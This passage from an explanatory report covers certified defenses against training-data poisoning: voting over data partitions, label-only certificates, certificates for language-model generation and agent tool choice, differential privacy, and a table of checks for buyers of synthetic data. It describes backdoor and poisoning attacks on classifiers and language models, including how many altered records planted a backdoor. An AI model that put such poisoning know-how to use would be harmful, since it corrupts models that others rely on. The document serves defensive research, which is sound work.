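The guarantee counts records that the attacker adds or removes. Replacing a record may count as two changes, because the old record leaves one part and the new one may enter another.

#### What the certificates cover

For realistic pictures, the guarantees cover only a small number of changes to the training data. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the classifier's answer for at least half of the test pictures if no more than nine training pictures were added or removed. Nine pictures are 0.018% of the training set, and Turner and colleagues altered 75 to plant a backdoor. On an easier dataset, the guarantee covered more than 500 changes. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) splits the data into smaller separate parts and trains each classifier on several of them,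 so the training sets overlap. This increased the share of CIFAR-10 pictures with a guarantee by up to 3.87 percentage points without reducing ordinary accuracy.

Guarantees are much stronger if the attacker can change only labels. The developer can then safely learn features from all the pictures and split up only the labels. With this version, Levine and Feizi certified half of the CIFAR-10 test pictures against more than 300 false labels.

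Mohgaonkar and colleagues improved on this by calculating how many false labels each classifier can withstand, instead of assuming that one could change its vote. For example, if ten classifiers vote 7 to 3 and each vote takes at least 40 false labels to change, an attacker needs at least 80 to produce a tie, compared with two under the older assumption. On CIFAR-10, a split into ten parts withstood 26.5% more false labels in the median case than a split into 1,000. The main results apply to idealised, infinitely wide networks, and the exact certificates cover only false labels, not altered pictures.

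Using fewer parts matters because splitting the data lowers accuracy. If a developer divides the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures into 1,000 parts, each classifier learns from only 50 pictures, about five per label. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) found the same problem in models that classify linked items, such as papers that cite one another. Accuracy fell as the number of parts rose, and a modified method restored it to 70–80% in most cases. When the attacker could alter both labels and links on smaller datasets, the data could be split into only about ten parts, and the method gave hardly any usable guarantee against even one change.

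#### Can a generator have a certificate?

Language models can also vote on each token. Each token depends on those before it, so one changed vote early in a sentence can alter everything that follows. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore certifies two properties. Stability means that the attacker can't change the text at all, while validity means that the attacker can't produce a particular harmful text, even if they can change some of the wording.

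It is easier to guarantee validity, meaning that no harmful token wins, than to guarantee that the winning token stays the same. If one token has 600 votes and another has 300, an attacker could change the winner by altering about 150 records, each moving one vote from the first token to the second. To make a harmful token win when it starts with no votes, the attacker would have to move about 300 votes to it.

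Ghitu and Wicker certified an agent's choice of software tools against changes to up to 0.5% of the dataset. For models trained on people's preferences, they certified the stability of passages only eight tokens long, and their guarantees were considerably weaker than for models trained on example answers. Voting also reduced the success rate of practical backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%. When the system is in use, however, every model in the vote has to run for every token. Their experiments cover fine-tuning, and splitting pretraining data would mean training many large models from scratch.

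Voting is also unsuitable for producing synthetic data, which should vary as the real data do. If a fifth of cats are ginger, each model's most likely answer for a cat's colour is some other colour, so a vote on those answers would never produce a ginger cat. A simple vote doesn't work for generated pictures either, because no two models will produce exactly the same picture of a cat.

Differential privacy offers a weaker guarantee that does apply to generators. Under the strict definition, altering one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, and altering k records can multiply it by at most e^(kε). With ε = 0.1, ten altered records can make a harmful result at most 2.7 times as likely. With ε = 1, the limit for ten records is a factor of about 22,000, which is no protection in most cases.

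### Checks for a buyer of synthetic data

A buyer can combine several checks, ideally using a small set of real records from a source that neither the supplier nor its data providers could influence.

| Check | What it can find | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare file hashes with the supplier's signed list | Files that someone changed after the supplier hashed them | Poison already in the files |
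| Read the provenance record | An unknown source, or a generator with a known problem | Poison that the supplier never noticed; false entries |
| Inspect 300 random records by hand | Wrong labels and visible marks, if common | Faint marks; any fault in one record per 1,000, which such a sample misses 74% of the time |
| Run outlier and spectral filters | A small group of records with a strong feature in common | Normal-looking records; a mark on every record with the same label |
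| Compare single features and pairs with trusted real data | Shifted counts and planted links between two features | Unlabeled features; patterns across three or more features; links too weak to stand out |
| Train a test classifier and search it for triggers | Small, fixed triggers | Faint triggers across the whole picture; errors planted for one particular input |
| Test that classifier on trusted real data | General damage and widespread wrong labels | Backdoors and single chosen errors, which leave ordinary accuracy intact |
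| Buy from a second supplier and compare the results | Poison in only one supplier's data | Poison in web data or a base model that both suppliers used |
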